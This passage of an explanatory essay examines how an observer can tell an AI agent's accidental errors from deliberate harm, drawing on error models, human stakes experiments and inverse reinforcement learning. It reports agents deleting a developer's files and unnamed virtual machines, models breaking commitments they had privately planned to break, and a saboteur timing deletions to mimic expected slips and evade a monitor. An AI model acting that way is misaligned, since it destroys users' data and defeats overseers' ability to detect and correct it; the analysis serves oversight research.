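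Their later method, JEEDS (Joint Estimation of Execution and Decision-making Skill), gets around this by using the scores on the board. It considers many combinations of a spread σ for the throws and a precision β for the choice of target. For each one it calculates V(t, σ), the average score from aiming at target t with that spread. The probability that a dart lands at point x is then

$$P(x\mid\sigma,\beta)=\sum_t \frac{e^{\beta V(t,\sigma)}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\beta V(t',\sigma)}}\;N(x;\,t,\sigma)$$

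where the fraction is the Boltzmann probability of aiming at t, and N is the normal density for landing at x after aiming at t. Bayes' rule updates the probability of every combination after each throw. Darts that scatter widely around the best target point to poor execution, while darts that land close together in a low-scoring area point to poor decisions. The target is also a clue to the spread, because an unsteady player should prefer an area where a near miss still scores.

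The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated spread after 1,000 throws by simulated players with spreads between 3 and 150 millimetres. It compares JEEDS with a version that keeps separate beliefs about the two skills instead of one belief about each combination.

| How the player chose targets | JEEDS | Separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best one | 5 mm | 7 mm |
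| Boltzmann choice | 6 mm | 26 mm |
| Epsilon-greedy choice | 7 mm | 26 mm |
| Deceptively | 15 mm | 19 mm |

JEEDS assumes Boltzmann choice, yet it did almost as well on players who used epsilon-greedy choice. Allowing for bad decisions at all mattered more for measuring execution than modeling those decisions correctly.

Decision skill was harder to estimate. In two of the three versions of darts, the estimates grew less accurate as the spread of the throws increased. One of these versions used a two-dimensional board whose scores were reshuffled before every throw. There, the estimates were very poor at spreads above 100 millimetres, because the throws were too scattered to show which target had been chosen. This is a problem for the carrier, which would find it harder to learn how well its neighbour decides what to delete than how often its neighbour's commands go astray.

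The deceptive players most resemble a hostile neighbour. To hide their skill, they accepted a fixed share of the best possible score and aimed as far from the best target as that share allowed. JEEDS performed worst on them because it assumes players care only about the score. The carrier doesn't know what its neighbour cares about, so it would have to infer those values along with both skills.

The researchers tested JEEDS on real data from the ten baseball pitchers who gave up the fewest walks per inning in 2021 and the ten who gave up the most. Walks per inning is a common measure of control. Using only pitch locations and their estimated value, JEEDS rated everyone in the first group as more accurate than everyone in the second. Its ranking by decision skill was very different, and six of the top ten came from the group with the most walks.

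Those estimates depend on the assumed shape of the errors. JEEDS assumes that throws scatter equally in all directions and that a player's accuracy never changes. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, dropped both assumptions, and in simulations their new method was far more accurate for players with lopsided scatter. JEEDS implied that 63% of the pitcher Chris Martin's fastballs would land in the strike zone if he aimed at its exact middle. The new method implied 95%, and the true figure is unknown.

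### The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 staff. The United States called the attack a mistake, and China rejected the explanation.

Thomas Pickering, the American diplomat who presented the findings in Beijing that June, said that the bombs had hit the building they were aimed at (Pickering 1999, in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*). A single wrong target explains all five hits, whereas five separate guidance failures leading to the same building would have been hard to believe. The American account therefore attributed the strike to a decision error, specifically a false belief.

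According to Pickering, the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, about 300 metres away. The CIA had its street address but not its coordinates. An intelligence officer estimated the position from the house numbers on parallel streets, assuming the numbering ran the same way on each, and mistakenly identified the embassy's location. Soldiers use this method to find their approximate position on the ground, and Pickering called it totally inappropriate for precision bombing.

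The stakes were high, and the Americans did have checks meant to protect embassies. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained to Congress why they failed in his prepared statement, *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy* (Tenet, 1999). Officials reviewed the target at three CIA meetings without questioning how the officer had located it, so the first mistake "took on the mantle of fact". The file sent to the military contained no warning that the location was uncertain. Reviewers in Europe then compared its coordinates with a database entry that came from the same analysis. The databases meant to flag embassies still listed this one at its old address, about four miles away, because nobody had entered its 1996 move.

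Several checks protect better than one only if they can fail separately. Three independent reviews that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in 1,000, but three reviews that rely on the same wrong address will all miss the error. Pickering acknowledged that the list of targets and the list of protected buildings did not come from independent sources. He also said that staff gave embassies little attention in the databases because embassies were not targets. Staff had concentrated on finding targets, although missing an embassy could do more harm than missing a target.

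Tenet described one intelligence officer who did have doubts. He remembered that the agency's headquarters was a block away from the marked building, and he telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the attack. On the night of the attack he called again and learned that the aircraft was already on its way. The people who took the call say they understood him to mean the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters. He never suspected that it was an embassy, so even his doubt did not reflect the full stakes.

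The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000), disputed every stage of this account. It said that the United States knew the layout of foreign missions in Belgrade well and must have known where the embassy was. It called it illogical to use an army field method to find a bombing target. It said that American databases were updated frequently and kept targets apart from protected sites, and that it was inconceivable for the review process to have missed all the errors. In April 2000 the United States reported that it had punished eight CIA officers and dismissed one of them. The ministry replied, in *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000), that the two buildings looked completely different and that failure at every level was "hard for people to believe".

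In terms of Bayes' rule, China was arguing that such an error was very improbable, because so capable an organisation would have had to fail several times. That argument is strong if the failures were independent and much weaker if one wrong address caused most of them. The field method still needs a separate explanation, and so does the silence of the American officials who had visited the new embassy. Tenet said that nobody had consulted those officials because nobody was looking for an embassy.

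Pickering argued mainly that the United States was very unlikely to have bombed the embassy on purpose. The bombing damaged relations with China and made it harder to end the war, for which Washington needed Chinese support at the United Nations. These stakes make a deliberate attack by the government less likely, but they would also make a careless one less likely if anybody involved had known what the building was. The argument therefore favours an accident only if those involved mistook the building for something else, and China refused to accept that they had.

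Pickering also had to address the theory that a few officials, who might not have shared the government's interests, had acted on their own. He replied that the errors had arisen in three separate areas, and that some of the database errors dated from 1997, when nobody could have foreseen the war. This is evidence against the theory that conspirators planted the errors, but weaker evidence against the possibility that someone knew in 1999 that the embassy was missing from the databases and took advantage of it. However, Pickering said that the investigation had found no evidence of any plot.

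A committee advising the prosecutor at the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, reviewed the case and recommended no investigation. It held that the aircrew were not responsible, because others had given them the wrong target, and that senior leaders had acted on wrong information from another agency. But the committee worked essentially from public documents, tended to assume that NATO countries' explanations were honest, and spoke to nobody who had directed or carried out the bombing. Its acceptance of the American account therefore adds little to the evidence Pickering and Tenet had already given.

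## Do people and artificial agents err less when errors cost more?

People generally err less when they have more at stake, though some errors hardly change with the stakes. In the clearest test, their error rate falls much more slowly than Boltzmann choice implies. Nobody can rerun the Belgrade review with less at stake to see whether the officials would have made more mistakes, but experimenters can vary the stakes of smaller decisions and count people's errors. How artificial agents respond to stakes depends a lot on which penalties their training included.

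### Costly deviations in coordination games

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, studied people who earned more when they made the same choice as their neighbours in a network. In 96% of decisions, people chose the myopic best response, the option that would pay them most if everyone else repeated their previous choice. They deviated in the other 4%, and did so less often when deviating would cost them more.

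Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, describe an experiment of this type in more detail. Groups of 20 people chose red or blue in each of 150 rounds. Each person had four neighbours and earned one unit for every neighbour who chose the same colour. The experimenters also gave each person a favourite colour, which paid a bonus of one unit in some groups and three in others. Choosing the worse colour therefore cost 1, 3, 5 or 7 units, depending on what the neighbours did. Mäs and Helbing fitted Boltzmann choice to the decisions and estimated a precision of 1.5, which implies these error rates:

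| Cost of choosing the worse colour | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.055% |
| 7 | 0.003% |

The choices follow the curve fairly well overall, but there are too few of them to confirm it at high costs. At a cost of 7, the curve implies one error in about 36,000 decisions, and the experiments produced only about 39,000 decisions across all costs. The sums were also small. The experimenters paid two Swiss francs per unit for three rounds drawn at random, so giving up 7 units in one round lowered a person's expected earnings by 0.28 francs. The two papers also share an author, a similar design and the 96% figure, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

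Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, got a different result from a similar game. Twelve groups of 20 students in Hong Kong played 200 rounds each. Students earned more by matching the rest of their group, but each group contained two camps that preferred different options. More than 92% of choices were myopic best responses. Students deviated less often when the best response paid more, but the payoff from deviating did not affect how often they did so. Under Boltzmann choice, both payoffs should matter equally, because the probability of deviating depends only on the difference between them.

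Lim and Neary point out that each of their treatments had 80 possible payoffs, while half of Mäs and Nax's had only six, so Lim and Neary's experiment could test more thoroughly how deviations depend on cost. They also note that Mäs and Nax did not tell people how the network was connected or what others earned. Lim and Neary's participants, students in Hong Kong, knew everyone's payoffs.

People's knowledge may matter more than the number of payoffs, because someone who knows what others want can deviate on purpose. The students deviated about half the time in the round after a deviation, compared with 3% to 4% of the time after a best response. In exit surveys, some said they had wanted to signal that they were unhappy with how the group was choosing. In one game, when one camp's favourite was everyone's best response, members of that camp deviated 2% of the time and members of the other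 camp 21%. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) quotes a similar finding from Mäs and Nax, whose participants deviated less when the best response was also their preferred option. Mäs and Helbing withheld information partly to prevent such strategies, but one of their participants still stuck to a favourite colour round after round, even though this lowered their payoff.

An experimenter who counts a student's deliberate deviation as an error is mistaken, because the student is giving up a little now in the hope of getting more later. The carrier could make the same mistake about the retailer's agent, since an act that seems to hurt the agent's results on one night may improve them over a month.

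Lim and Neary's result is also weaker evidence against stakes-sensitivity than it seems, because in their game the payoff from the best response is closely linked to the payoff from deviating. In one version, when nine others have chosen an option, a student in the larger camp earns 0.27 by choosing it too and 0.23 otherwise. When 18 others have chosen it, the payoffs are 0.54 and 0.02. The best response then earns twice as much, and the loss from deviating rises from 0.04 to 0.52. For students in the same camp with the same best response, a higher payoff from that response always means a costlier deviation. The regression can separate the two payoffs only by pooling different camps and situations, and even the effect of the best-response payoff is clear in just one of the game's three versions. The experiment counts against the exact Boltzmann formula but leaves open whether costly errors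 are rarer.

Deviations also became less frequent over the 200 rounds, which Lim and Neary interpret as learning. An observer who estimated a neighbour's error rate from its first week would probably overestimate its later rate, even if the stakes stayed the same.

### How quickly errors fall as the reward rises

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) studied people who decided alone and so had no one to signal to. They showed 52 students screens with 100 red and blue balls and asked them to bet on whether 49 or 51 were red. The students had no time limit, so they could find the answer by counting. A correct bet earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. The students answered 50 questions at each reward.

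The table compares their errors with two stakes-sensitive models, each set to match the error rate at the lowest reward.

| Reward for a correct answer | Observed errors | Logarithmic control cost | Boltzmann choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 40 points | 29% | 5.8% | 0.35% |
| 70 points | 28% | 3.4% | 0.005% |
| 95 points | 25% | 2.5% | 0.0001% |

Increasing the reward 19-fold reduced errors by only about a quarter. Even the logarithmic control cost predicts a far steeper decline, roughly in inverse proportion to the loss. If the carrier assumed that its neighbour behaved like these students, the constant rate would be the least inaccurate of the three simple models.

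Averaging could flatten the curve even if each student followed Boltzmann choice exactly, because students differ in precision. Some were close to guessing at both the lowest and the highest reward, and others were nearly always right at both. But the slow response also shows up in individuals. When Dean and Neligh compared pairs of rewards for each person, accuracy rose significantly less than Boltzmann choice predicts in 66 of 221 comparisons, and significantly more in 8. In the version published in 2023, they reach the same conclusion about entropy costs and find that a more flexible cost of attention fits better.

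These stakes were also tiny. Only one of the 200 questions counted for payment, so a correct answer was worth on average about 1 cent at the lowest reward and 19 cents at the highest, which many people would consider too little for counting 100 balls.

Two more of Dean and Neligh's experiments suggest that error rates depend on more than the size of the loss. In one, 23 students judged whether the number of red balls was above or below a threshold. They made more errors when the number was close to the threshold, although the payoff was the same. Each additional ball of distance raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Similarly, an agent may confuse two archives more often when their names differ by one character than when their names are quite different, even if it would lose the same amount from either mistake.

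In the other experiment, 28 students chose between two options. The first paid 50 points for certain, and the second paid slightly more if 51 balls were red and less if 49 were. When 51 were red, students chose the second option 28% of the time. The experimenters then added a third option that paid 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing if 51 were. When 51 were red, students now chose the second option 56% of the time, although its payoff had not changed. The third option made it worth finding out how many balls were red, and students who found out that 51 were could see that the second option was best. By the same reasoning, one valuable file in a folder could make an agent more careful with everything else in it.

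### Lapses of attention and errors of understanding

Higher stakes seem to reduce lapses of attention more than other errors. In *Not all benefits are equal*, Chidharom, Vogel and Rosenberg (2026) had 30 people press a key for nine out of ten characters and hold back for the rest. For example, some pressed for odd numbers and held back for even ones. A person who presses at the wrong moment knows the rule and wants to follow it, so the error is close to a pure execution slip.

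With nothing at stake, people pressed wrongly on 32.7% of the occasions when they should have held back. This error rate fell to 21.4% when an error cost them 20 cents, 17.8% when a correct response earned them 20 cents, and 14.8% when both incentives applied. Adding the first incentive reduced the error rate by 11 to 15 percentage points, while adding the second reduced it by only another 3 to 7. People also responded more slowly with both incentives, taking an average of 444 milliseconds, compared with 420 when nothing was at stake.

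Before every 20 characters, people saw a coloured signal showing what was at stake, so they knew when it was worth taking care. An agent that doesn't know which folders matter can't save its attention for the ones that do.

Taking more care does little to help someone who has misunderstood the problem. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on questions that people tend to get wrong. They offered some students a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, more than a typical month's income for them. Students offered the larger bonus spent 39% longer, but their answers were hardly better.

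| Type of question | Correct with the ordinary bonus | Change with a hundred times the bonus (percentage points) | Gain that the data rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +9.9 | above 18 |
| Updating a probability, stated abstractly | 11% | −2.7 | above 4 |
| Updating a probability, stated as counts of people | 25% | +7.5 | above 18 |
| Logic puzzle about cards | 19% | −4.8 | above 3 |
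| The same puzzle about drinkers' ages | 59% | +2.8 | above 14 |

Only the first change is statistically distinguishable from zero. In another task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, and the larger bonus did not reduce that number's influence on their estimates. Enke and colleagues also asked 68 researchers and students familiar with experimental economics to forecast the results. On average, these forecasters predicted that the larger bonus would improve performance by about 25%.

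Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people resist a hasty answer but doesn't give them the right way to look at a problem. In one of the sums, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but a quick check shows that the total would then be 120. The abstract logic puzzle has no such easy check. Across all the tasks, an extra minute of thought was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. The students were also fairly confident of their answers, so they had little reason to keep checking.

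The questions about probability resemble the carrier's problem. In one, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer, but most people give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is. An engineer who neglects how rare hostile neighbours are will make the same mistake about a deletion, and may still make it when the archive is more valuable. People don't always neglect such information. When Dean and Neligh varied the prior probability of each number of red balls and told students what it was, the students adjusted their choices with little sign of neglect.

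A mixture of lapses and misunderstandings can look like a weak response to stakes. Suppose a person misunderstands a task 20% of the time and otherwise has a lapse 10% of the time, so they err 28% of the time. If higher stakes make their lapses ten times rarer, they still err almost 21% of the time. An observer who saw only the totals would conclude that higher stakes reduce errors by about a quarter, when in fact they nearly eliminate lapses and don't affect misunderstandings. In the carrier's case, it may be reasonable to assume that careless typing declines steeply as stakes rise, but not that mistaken beliefs do.

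Errors were common in all these experiments, and the experimenters mainly measured the consequences for the person who made them. The carrier wants to know about an error that happens perhaps once in 250 or once in 5,000 nights and mostly harms somebody else. The experiments support assuming some response to stakes, but they don't support any particular rate for an error like that.

### Random acts in training

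The programmer of an epsilon-greedy learning agent sets the rate of random acts, epsilon, so it is known and doesn't have to be estimated. With ten possible acts and an epsilon of 0.05, the agent takes each inferior act 0.5% of the time. Programmers usually lower epsilon during training and often set it to zero before deploying the agent, so random acts are dangerous mainly when an agent trains on a live system.

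Exploration can still affect how careful the trained agent is. Suppose the retailer's agent saves 1 unit by working directly in the shared store, but its next choice then has a 0.5% chance of being a random act that wipes the archive, worth 1,000. Some learning rules calculate the value of each act as if the agent will choose perfectly from then on. Under such a rule, the agent counts only the saving of 1 and works in the shared store. Other rules calculate the value from what the agent actually does next, including random acts. Under one of these, the agent also counts an expected loss of 5 and learns to work elsewhere. It makes as many random moves as before, but they no longer reach the archive, just as a safety margin keeps clock faults from affecting the carrier's records.

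Another common method pays the agent a bonus for varied behaviour. The programmer adds to the training reward the entropy of the agent's choices divided by β. The earlier derivation from an entropy cost applies here too, so the best behaviour under this bonus is Boltzmann choice with precision β. When the agent makes a series of decisions, the formula becomes

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

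where s is the situation and Q(s,a) is the total the agent can expect after taking act a, including later rewards and later bonuses. For an agent at this optimum, Boltzmann choice follows from the way it was trained, and the programmer knows the precision.

### Stakes that the training reward leaves out

Such an agent is stakes-sensitive, but only to the stakes included in its training reward. If the reward depends on freed space but not on the carrier's records, deleting those records doesn't lower it, and the agent behaves like the indifferent agent in the first example. Suppose instead that the reward subtracts 5 for any deletion outside the retailer's folders, however large. The agent will rarely delete the carrier's files, but it will be as likely to delete 40,000 of them by mistake as to delete one. Pass-or-fail penalties like this are easy to program, but they make the agent insensitive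 to how much harm a failure does, even though it follows the Boltzmann formula exactly.

An agent also has to learn what its acts lead to, and it learns least about situations it rarely meets. Suppose a clean-up command is harmless 9,999 times in 10,000 and otherwise wipes an archive. An agent that tries the command 1,000 times in training has a 90% chance of never seeing the damage, and it may then treat the command as perfectly safe. Making the archive more valuable would not change that 90%. An agent that saw the damage once, and relied only on its own experience, would overestimate its probability tenfold.

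More training doesn't necessarily solve this. Once an agent learns that an act is bad, it mostly avoids it and so learns little more about it. It can end up with accurate values for everyday choices but only rough ones for disasters. The agent then applies Boltzmann choice to these values, and an observer who assumes they are accurate will find it almost impossible to believe that its worst accidents were accidents.

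### Repeated and varying errors in language models

The retailer's agent probably runs on a language model, which generates text in a way that resembles Boltzmann choice. At each step the model scores every possible next fragment of text, and the software that runs it usually picks one with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. But the score reflects how likely the fragment is to come next, given the model's training, not what anyone would lose by it. Suppose a file path consists of 30 fragments and the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting each one wrong. About 0.3% of its paths will then contain an error, and that rate won't be lower when the path leads to something valuable unless training has made the model more accurate in such cases.

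Fine-tuning can do this. Developers often reward a model for good answers while penalising it for departing from the original model's behaviour. At the optimum, the probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by the exponential of precision times reward, which is the earlier formula with prior weights. Suppose the original model issues a destructive command in 1% of cases. If developers lower the command's reward by 5 at a precision of 1, the trained model issues it about once in 15,000 cases. If the grader never notices the damage, the rate stays near 1%. Real training stops short of the optimum, so these figures indicate the direction of the effect more than its size.

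Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error repeats from one run to the next and how much varies. They generally gave each model the same question at least 30 times. The error that remains in the model's average answer is the bias, and the scatter around that average is the variance:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025.

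The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency between attempts. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer answers were more inconsistent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. The pattern is therefore not fully explained by harder questions taking longer. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

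From these results, Hägele and colleagues expect that more capable AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would support the carrier's engineers if they lean towards an accident, but the measure has a limitation when the harm is rare. On the programming problems, automatic tests check the model's code. If a model passes a given test in a share p of its runs, its mean squared error is 1 − p. The squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the share of the error that varies is

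$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p}=p$$

If the model fails the test in one run out of ten, 90% of its error is variance, and if it fails in one run out of 5,000, 99.98% is. Any rare failure therefore counts as inconsistent, whatever its cause. An agent that wiped its neighbour's archive on purpose in one run out of 5,000 would get the same score as an agent that did so by accident equally often.

Repetition doesn't reveal a motive either. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question in all 30 runs most likely has a false belief about chemistry. If the retailer reran its agent on a copy of the store and the agent deleted the carrier's records every time, that would rule out a random slip, but the agent might still believe that the records were its own.

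Hägele and colleagues did not vary the consequences of an error, so their results don't give the carrier a precision value for the Boltzmann formula. A direct test would give a model the same clean-up task many times and change only the stated consequences of losing the files. If the model were insensitive to stakes, its error rate would stay the same. If errors became rarer as the stated consequences got worse, the split between repeated and varying errors would help show whether the warning had corrected a false belief or reduced lapses. The test should also include valuable files with no warning, since the carrier's archive may not be labelled with its value.

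### Which error model fits the Claude Code deletion?

An observer of a real incident usually sees only one run. The Claude Code deletion is unusually informative because its cause is known. The agent mistook pointers to the developer's working files for ordinary folders in a test copy.

Neither independent slips nor Boltzmann choice with correct beliefs plausibly explains so many deletions, so the record fits a single decision error. Once the agent believed the folders were part of the copy, clearing them was the best way to do its job, and the real value of the files did not affect what it did.

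That makes the error insensitive to the actual stakes, but it doesn't show that the agent ignores stakes in general. As far as it knew, it was clearing a test copy, where a mistake would do little harm. An agent that takes great care with anything it believes to be valuable could have made the same error. To find out whether this agent ignores stakes, the developer would need to know whether it checks for pointers more often when it knows that important files are nearby.

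The OpenAI model that removed three virtual machines its user had not named is harder to excuse in this way. It had failed to find the right names, so it had reason to doubt its choice and could have asked the user. An agent that multiplied its chance of being wrong by the possible loss would probably have asked. Either the model responded weakly to the stakes, or it never considered that the machines might hold something important.

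Collections of incidents, such as the one Zhong and colleagues gathered, can't show how error rates depend on stakes, because people are much more likely to report a lost archive than a lost scratch file. Serious errors could be far rarer than minor ones and still make up most of the reports.

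## What does an observer get wrong by assuming the wrong error model?

The carrier can't learn from incident reports how an agent's errors depend on the stakes, so it has to assume an error model, which may be wrong. AI researchers run the same risk in inverse reinforcement learning, a kind of inverse planning in which a program watches an agent and infers how much it values each outcome (its reward function). *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes Boltzmann choice as the standard model of human decisions in this field.

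### Mistaking constant slips for weak preferences

Suppose the retailer's agent is fully caring and slips 1% of the time whatever is at stake. A Boltzmann observer with a long record of its choices can turn each error rate e into a loss by running the formula backwards:

$$L = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

At precision 1, the observer infers a loss of 4.6 from an error rate of 0.01. The error rate is the same for every file, so the observer infers the same loss for each. In the table, the agent gains nothing by deleting the carrier's files, so the agent's true loss equals the harm and its true weight on harm is −1.

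| Files at risk | Harm, and true loss | Inferred loss | Inferred weight on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scratch file | 2 | 4.6 | −2.3 |
| A day's records | 10 | 4.6 | −0.46 |
| The archive | 98 | 4.6 | −0.047 |

The observer overestimates how much the agent cares about scratch files and concludes that it hardly cares about the archive. Changing the precision doesn't help. At 0.1, every inferred loss is 46.

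This observer can still reach the right verdict on the deletion. It inferred a loss of 4.6, so it correctly expects a caring agent to delete the archive by mistake 1% of the time. It would therefore excuse the deletion, but it might still lock the agent out because the agent seems to care so little about the archive. An observer that sets the loss equal to the harm gets the verdict wrong, because at a loss of 98 it expects almost no accidents.

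The observer could instead fit a single weight to all files. If each of the three levels has the same number of choices, the best-fitting weight is about −0.32. The model then predicts errors in 35% of choices with scratch files, 4% with a day's records and less than one in a trillion with the archive, while the true rate is 1% in all three cases.

Psychologists who study perception have the same problem with lapses of attention. *Psychophysical measurements in children* notes that nobody can identify a lapse from the data, because it looks like any other wrong answer. If a model leaves out lapses, a few of them can make a person seem much less sensitive to differences than they are. In simulations for *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, allowing for lapses reduced accuracy only slightly when no lapses occurred.

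### Excusing acts that are almost never mistakes

Now suppose the retailer's agent follows Boltzmann choice at precision 1, and the observer assumes a constant error rate. The observer estimates that rate from minor errors with a loss of 4.6, which the agent makes 1% of the time. For an error involving an archive, with a loss of 10, the true rate is about one in 22,000, so the observer's estimate is 220 times too high.

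Using the same 1 in 1,000 prior chance of hostility as before, this observer thinks the deletion of an archive is 91% likely to be an accident, when the correct figure is 4.5%. If it excused every such deletion, it would excuse about 21 saboteurs for every honest mistake.

According to *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, leaving lapses out of a model of human choice makes people's strategies look worse than they are, but including them can hide real faults in a strategy. This second risk also applies to research on harmful choices. *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* models people who trade money against pain, and attributes some harmful choices to response errors by people who meant to choose the helpful option. If the assumed error rate is too high, the model will also count deliberate harmful choices as errors.

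### How a saboteur can exploit a forgiving observer

A hostile agent that knows the observer expects slips on 1% of nights can delete the archive on a random 1% of nights. The record of deletions is then as probable under sabotage as under accident, so it never changes the observer's opinion. If the carrier restores the archive each time, it will keep losing the archive three or four times a year.

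A Boltzmann observer that allows for such a patient saboteur does much better. When the loss is 10, a saboteur is about 220 times as likely as a caring agent to make each deletion, while each quiet night raises the odds that the agent is caring by only 1%. If the observer starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the agent is caring, two deletions in 200 nights shift them to about 7 to 1 that it is a saboteur.

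The constant-rate observer is even easier to fool if it expects hostile agents to strike at nearly every opportunity. In the earlier example, a hostile agent deleted the records with probability 0.99, so each deletion divides the odds of caring by 99 and each night without one multiplies them by 99. A saboteur could delete the records every other night and look as trustworthy as on the first day. Counting the deletions would expose it, because 50% is far above the 1% rate expected of a caring agent, but an observer that only compares these two types never checks whether either fits the evidence.

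AI agents sometimes plan to break their word. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), language models made commitments in six repeated games and often broke them. GPT-5.2 broke 15% of its commitments in one game and 97% in another, while Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 62%. In most cases, the agent had already described the deviation in its private plan. An observer that attributed these broken commitments to accidental slips at a fixed rate would have been wrong about most of them.

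### What an observer can still learn from a wrong model

An observer with the wrong model doesn't get everything wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches are harmless, and they extended the analysis in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They treat an error model as a rule f that turns a reward function into behaviour. The agent really follows another rule, g. If its true reward function is R*, the observer sees the behaviour g(R*) and looks for a reward function R that would explain it under its own model:

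$$f(R) = g(R^*)$$

The observer's model is robust to this mismatch if, for every R*, every R that solves the equation is close enough to R*. Robustness also requires that the model can account for any behaviour g produces and that it gives close enough answers when the model is correct. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so the observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each act.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for "close enough". Under the weaker one, R and R* must have the same best behaviour. A Boltzmann observer meets this standard if and only if two conditions hold in every situation:

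- the agent takes every available act with some positive probability
- the acts it takes most often are exactly its best acts, including any ties.

This is because the Boltzmann formula always assigns the highest value to the most frequent act. If that act really is the best, the observer identifies it correctly, however the agent distributes its errors. Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible learning programs would not need the first condition, because they would treat an unobserved act as very unlikely rather than impossible.

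An epsilon-greedy agent meets both conditions if it chooses tied best acts equally often. Suppose it clears only its own files 98% of the time, mistakenly deletes a scratch file 1% of the time, and mistakenly deletes the archive 1% of the time. The Boltzmann observer correctly infers that clearing only its own files is best. But if the agent has two equally good ways to clear them and uses one nine times as often out of habit, the observer wrongly infers that the other is worse by 2.2.

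*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for attitudes to financial risk. A learning program can identify which of several candidate attitudes a person has, whatever the pattern of their errors, as long as they don't choose completely at random.

### How the ranking of worse acts gets lost

Skalse and Abate's stricter standard requires the inferred and true reward functions to rank all ways of behaving in the same order. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice meets this standard if the agent does follow Boltzmann choice, even if the observer has the precision wrong. A wrong precision multiplies every inferred loss by the same factor, so the order doesn't change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same rescaling. If the observer's model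 differs from the agent's in anything other than precision, the observer gets the order wrong for at least some reward functions.

The epsilon-greedy agent's true losses are 2 for the scratch file and 98 for the archive, but the observer infers 4.6 for both. By the agent's own values, deleting the scratch file one night in ten gives an average loss of 0.2 a night, and deleting the archive one night in 100 gives 0.98. By the inferred values, the average losses are 0.46 and 0.046, so the observer wrongly concludes that the agent would rather risk the archive.

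Habit can even make the observer rank the losses from the two acts in the wrong order. If the agent types the archive's path so often that it deletes the archive by mistake 2% of the time and the scratch file 0.5% of the time, the observer infers a loss of 3.9 for the archive and 5.3 for the scratch file.

Rankings can also be wrong when a program learns them from people's comparisons of a language model's answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in two groups, where people's preferences don't fit the logistic formula that Boltzmann choice implies. People prefer the first group by the average log odds of their choices, but the best-fitting logistic model gives that group the lower average score.

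The carrier's verdict depends on how much the agent cares, which an observer can't infer from the best act alone. In the first example, a fully caring agent lost 98 by deleting the records and a barely caring agent lost 3. Both do best by leaving the records alone, so an observer that knows only the best act can't tell them apart. But under Boltzmann choice, the barely caring agent often deletes the records by accident, while the fully caring agent practically never does. Given enough data, knowing the best act would at least separate both from a hostile agent, but the carrier has seen only one deletion.

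An agent with a false belief can act wrongly even when it chooses the act that looks best to it. In an earlier example, a caring agent that was certain the carrier's records were its own deleted them with probability 0.88, the same as an indifferent agent. A Boltzmann observer that knows whose records they are infers that the agent gains 2 from deleting them and concludes that it is indifferent. The observer in the maze experiment likewise settled on the wrong gem after the agent made an irreversible mistake.

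According to Skalse and Abate, none of the standard models is robust to even the smallest error about the consequences of acts or how much the agent discounts the future. An observer that is wrong about either will misread at least some possible reward functions. The carrier would therefore need to know, for example, whether the retailer's agent can recover files from the recycle bin.

### Small errors in the model

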